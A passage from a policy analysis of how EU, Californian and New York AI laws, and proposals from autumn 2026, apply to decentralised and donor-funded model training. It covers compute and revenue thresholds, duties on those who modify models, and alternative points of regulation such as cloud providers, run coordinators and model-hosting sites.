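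Every provider must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content using a European Commission template. Covenant AI could write most of that summary easily, because nearly all of its training text came from one public collection. Summarising the training content of Teutonic-I would be much harder. Contestants could train on any data they liked and did not have to disclose it, so the organisers may not know what went into the model they published.

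Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is €15 million, which is more than the computing for Marin's largest run was worth. The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model, but for open weights that could mean little more than removing the download page.

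Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter complaining that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about compute.

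### People who change a model

Someone who modifies another developer's model can become a provider too. The European Commission normally treats them as one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Covenant-72B, a third is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $300,000 of computing at the B200 rate. The fine-tuning that produced the chat version took just over 1% of the original compute, so someone outside the project could repeat it without becoming a provider. A modifier who passes the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data.

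If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute it took to train the original model, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold. For a model below the systemic-risk level, that is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

A series of small changes could get around the rule. Suppose that a dozen unconnected people improve Covenant-72B in turn, and each uses 30% of the compute that has gone into it so far:

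**4.8 × 10²³ × 1.3¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

The final model would be above the systemic-risk threshold, although none of the twelve had passed the one-third limit. The Teutonic contest works much like this, with 203 winners who each improved on the last. The Commission has some room to respond, because the limit is only indicative and the underlying test is whether a change significantly affects what the model can do or how dangerous it is. The Commission could also decide that contestants were working on the organisers' behalf, which would make the organisers the provider.

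### California and New York

California's governor signed the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, known as SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 to bring the act closer to California's law, and that the amendments take effect on 1 January 2027.

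The California and New York laws now share two definitions. A frontier developer is someone who has trained a broadly capable model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers in New York must publish safety protocols, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the maximum penalties as $1 million per violation in California and, in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

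No donor-funded or decentralised run has come near the compute test. If one did, the revenue test would probably still exclude its organiser from the stricter duties. Open Athena is funded by donations, and Prime Intellect's annualised revenue is a little over $100 million. Even if Bittensor counted as a single business, the 3,600 TAO it creates each day would be worth only about $340 million a year at the price after Covenant AI left. California's law defines affiliates by control, so a foundation's wealth would not count simply because it paid for the chips.

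New York's original bill would have worked better here. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. At the B200 rate, 10²⁶ operations cost about $190 million, so a non-profit that trained such a model would have met both tests whatever its revenue. However, a cost test would require somebody to put a price on donated machines, which would be difficult.

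The revenue test spares small organisations paperwork that a large company can easily handle. But SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a model could contribute to one whatever its developer's revenue.

Neither compute test works well when many people train a model together. If 100 peers shared a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally, each would have done 2 × 10²⁴, far below the threshold. A court could decide that the organiser trained the model and count the whole run towards the threshold. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act and might be able to settle the question before a case arises.

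### The proposals of autumn 2026

Two prominent proposals focus on the leading companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) is a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) lists six companies that have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. None of the non-profits or networks described here is among them.

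Dario Amodei (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes binding rules for frontier labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. The power to block training could in principle apply to a network, but evaluators can work inside a developer only if it has staff and a workplace.

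The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, could reach further than rules based on a developer's size or revenue, because it would ban kinds of systems. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill has not become law, and if it did, the government would still have to find someone to prosecute.

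### Other places to apply rules

Governments could also regulate the people and companies that a shared run depends on.

**Chip export rules** apply to buyers abroad, including anyone in a restricted country who wants to join a training run like Covenant-72B's. They don't affect peers in countries that can buy the chips freely. Ansari points out that the rules alone can't confirm who uses a chip after its sale or stop people from combining weaker ones. The rules also deny chips to universities in restricted countries, whatever they want to study.

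**Duties on cloud companies** affect the people who rent computing power from them. A 2023 US executive order required reports on clusters that had fast internal networks and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Reaching that speed takes about 44,000 B200s running at their peak. Marin's 768 chips had about 2% of that speed, and a single Covenant-72B peer had less than 0.02%. A threshold low enough to cover one peer would also cover every university laboratory with an eight-chip server.

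Total use over time would be a better measure. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and flag customers who approach a legal threshold, without looking at their data or code. Most researchers would notice only an identity check. But the method would miss privately owned machines and training runs split between cloud companies that don't share records.

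**Duties on coordinators** would hinder research the least for what they achieve. Every large shared run so far has had an organiser. The law could require organisers of runs above a set size to name a responsible person, record what went into the model and test it before release. Covenant AI or Open Athena could do this for a small fraction of the cost of training. The duties would burden volunteers with no legal organisation, like the early EleutherAI, so the threshold should be well above what hobbyists can afford. They would also give people who dislike regulation a reason to build networks without a coordinator, which Kryś and colleagues worry about.

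**Duties on model-hosting sites** could cover some models that have no coordinator. Hugging Face could refuse to list a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP until someone took responsibility for it. This would affect few of the models that researchers upload. An anonymous group could still share its files directly, but would reach fewer people. Letting sites remove models whenever somebody complains would be riskier for research. A site that feared a fine might have deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 as soon as Stability AI complained.

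**Rules on use** apply whoever trained the model. They work best against businesses that operate openly and would least affect researchers who only study models. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. According to Orrick, the ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards if such images are foreseeable and people can reproduce them. A company that offered an image model like Unstable Diffusion's to the public would therefore need safeguards, even if a crowd had paid for the training. The July amendments postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027.
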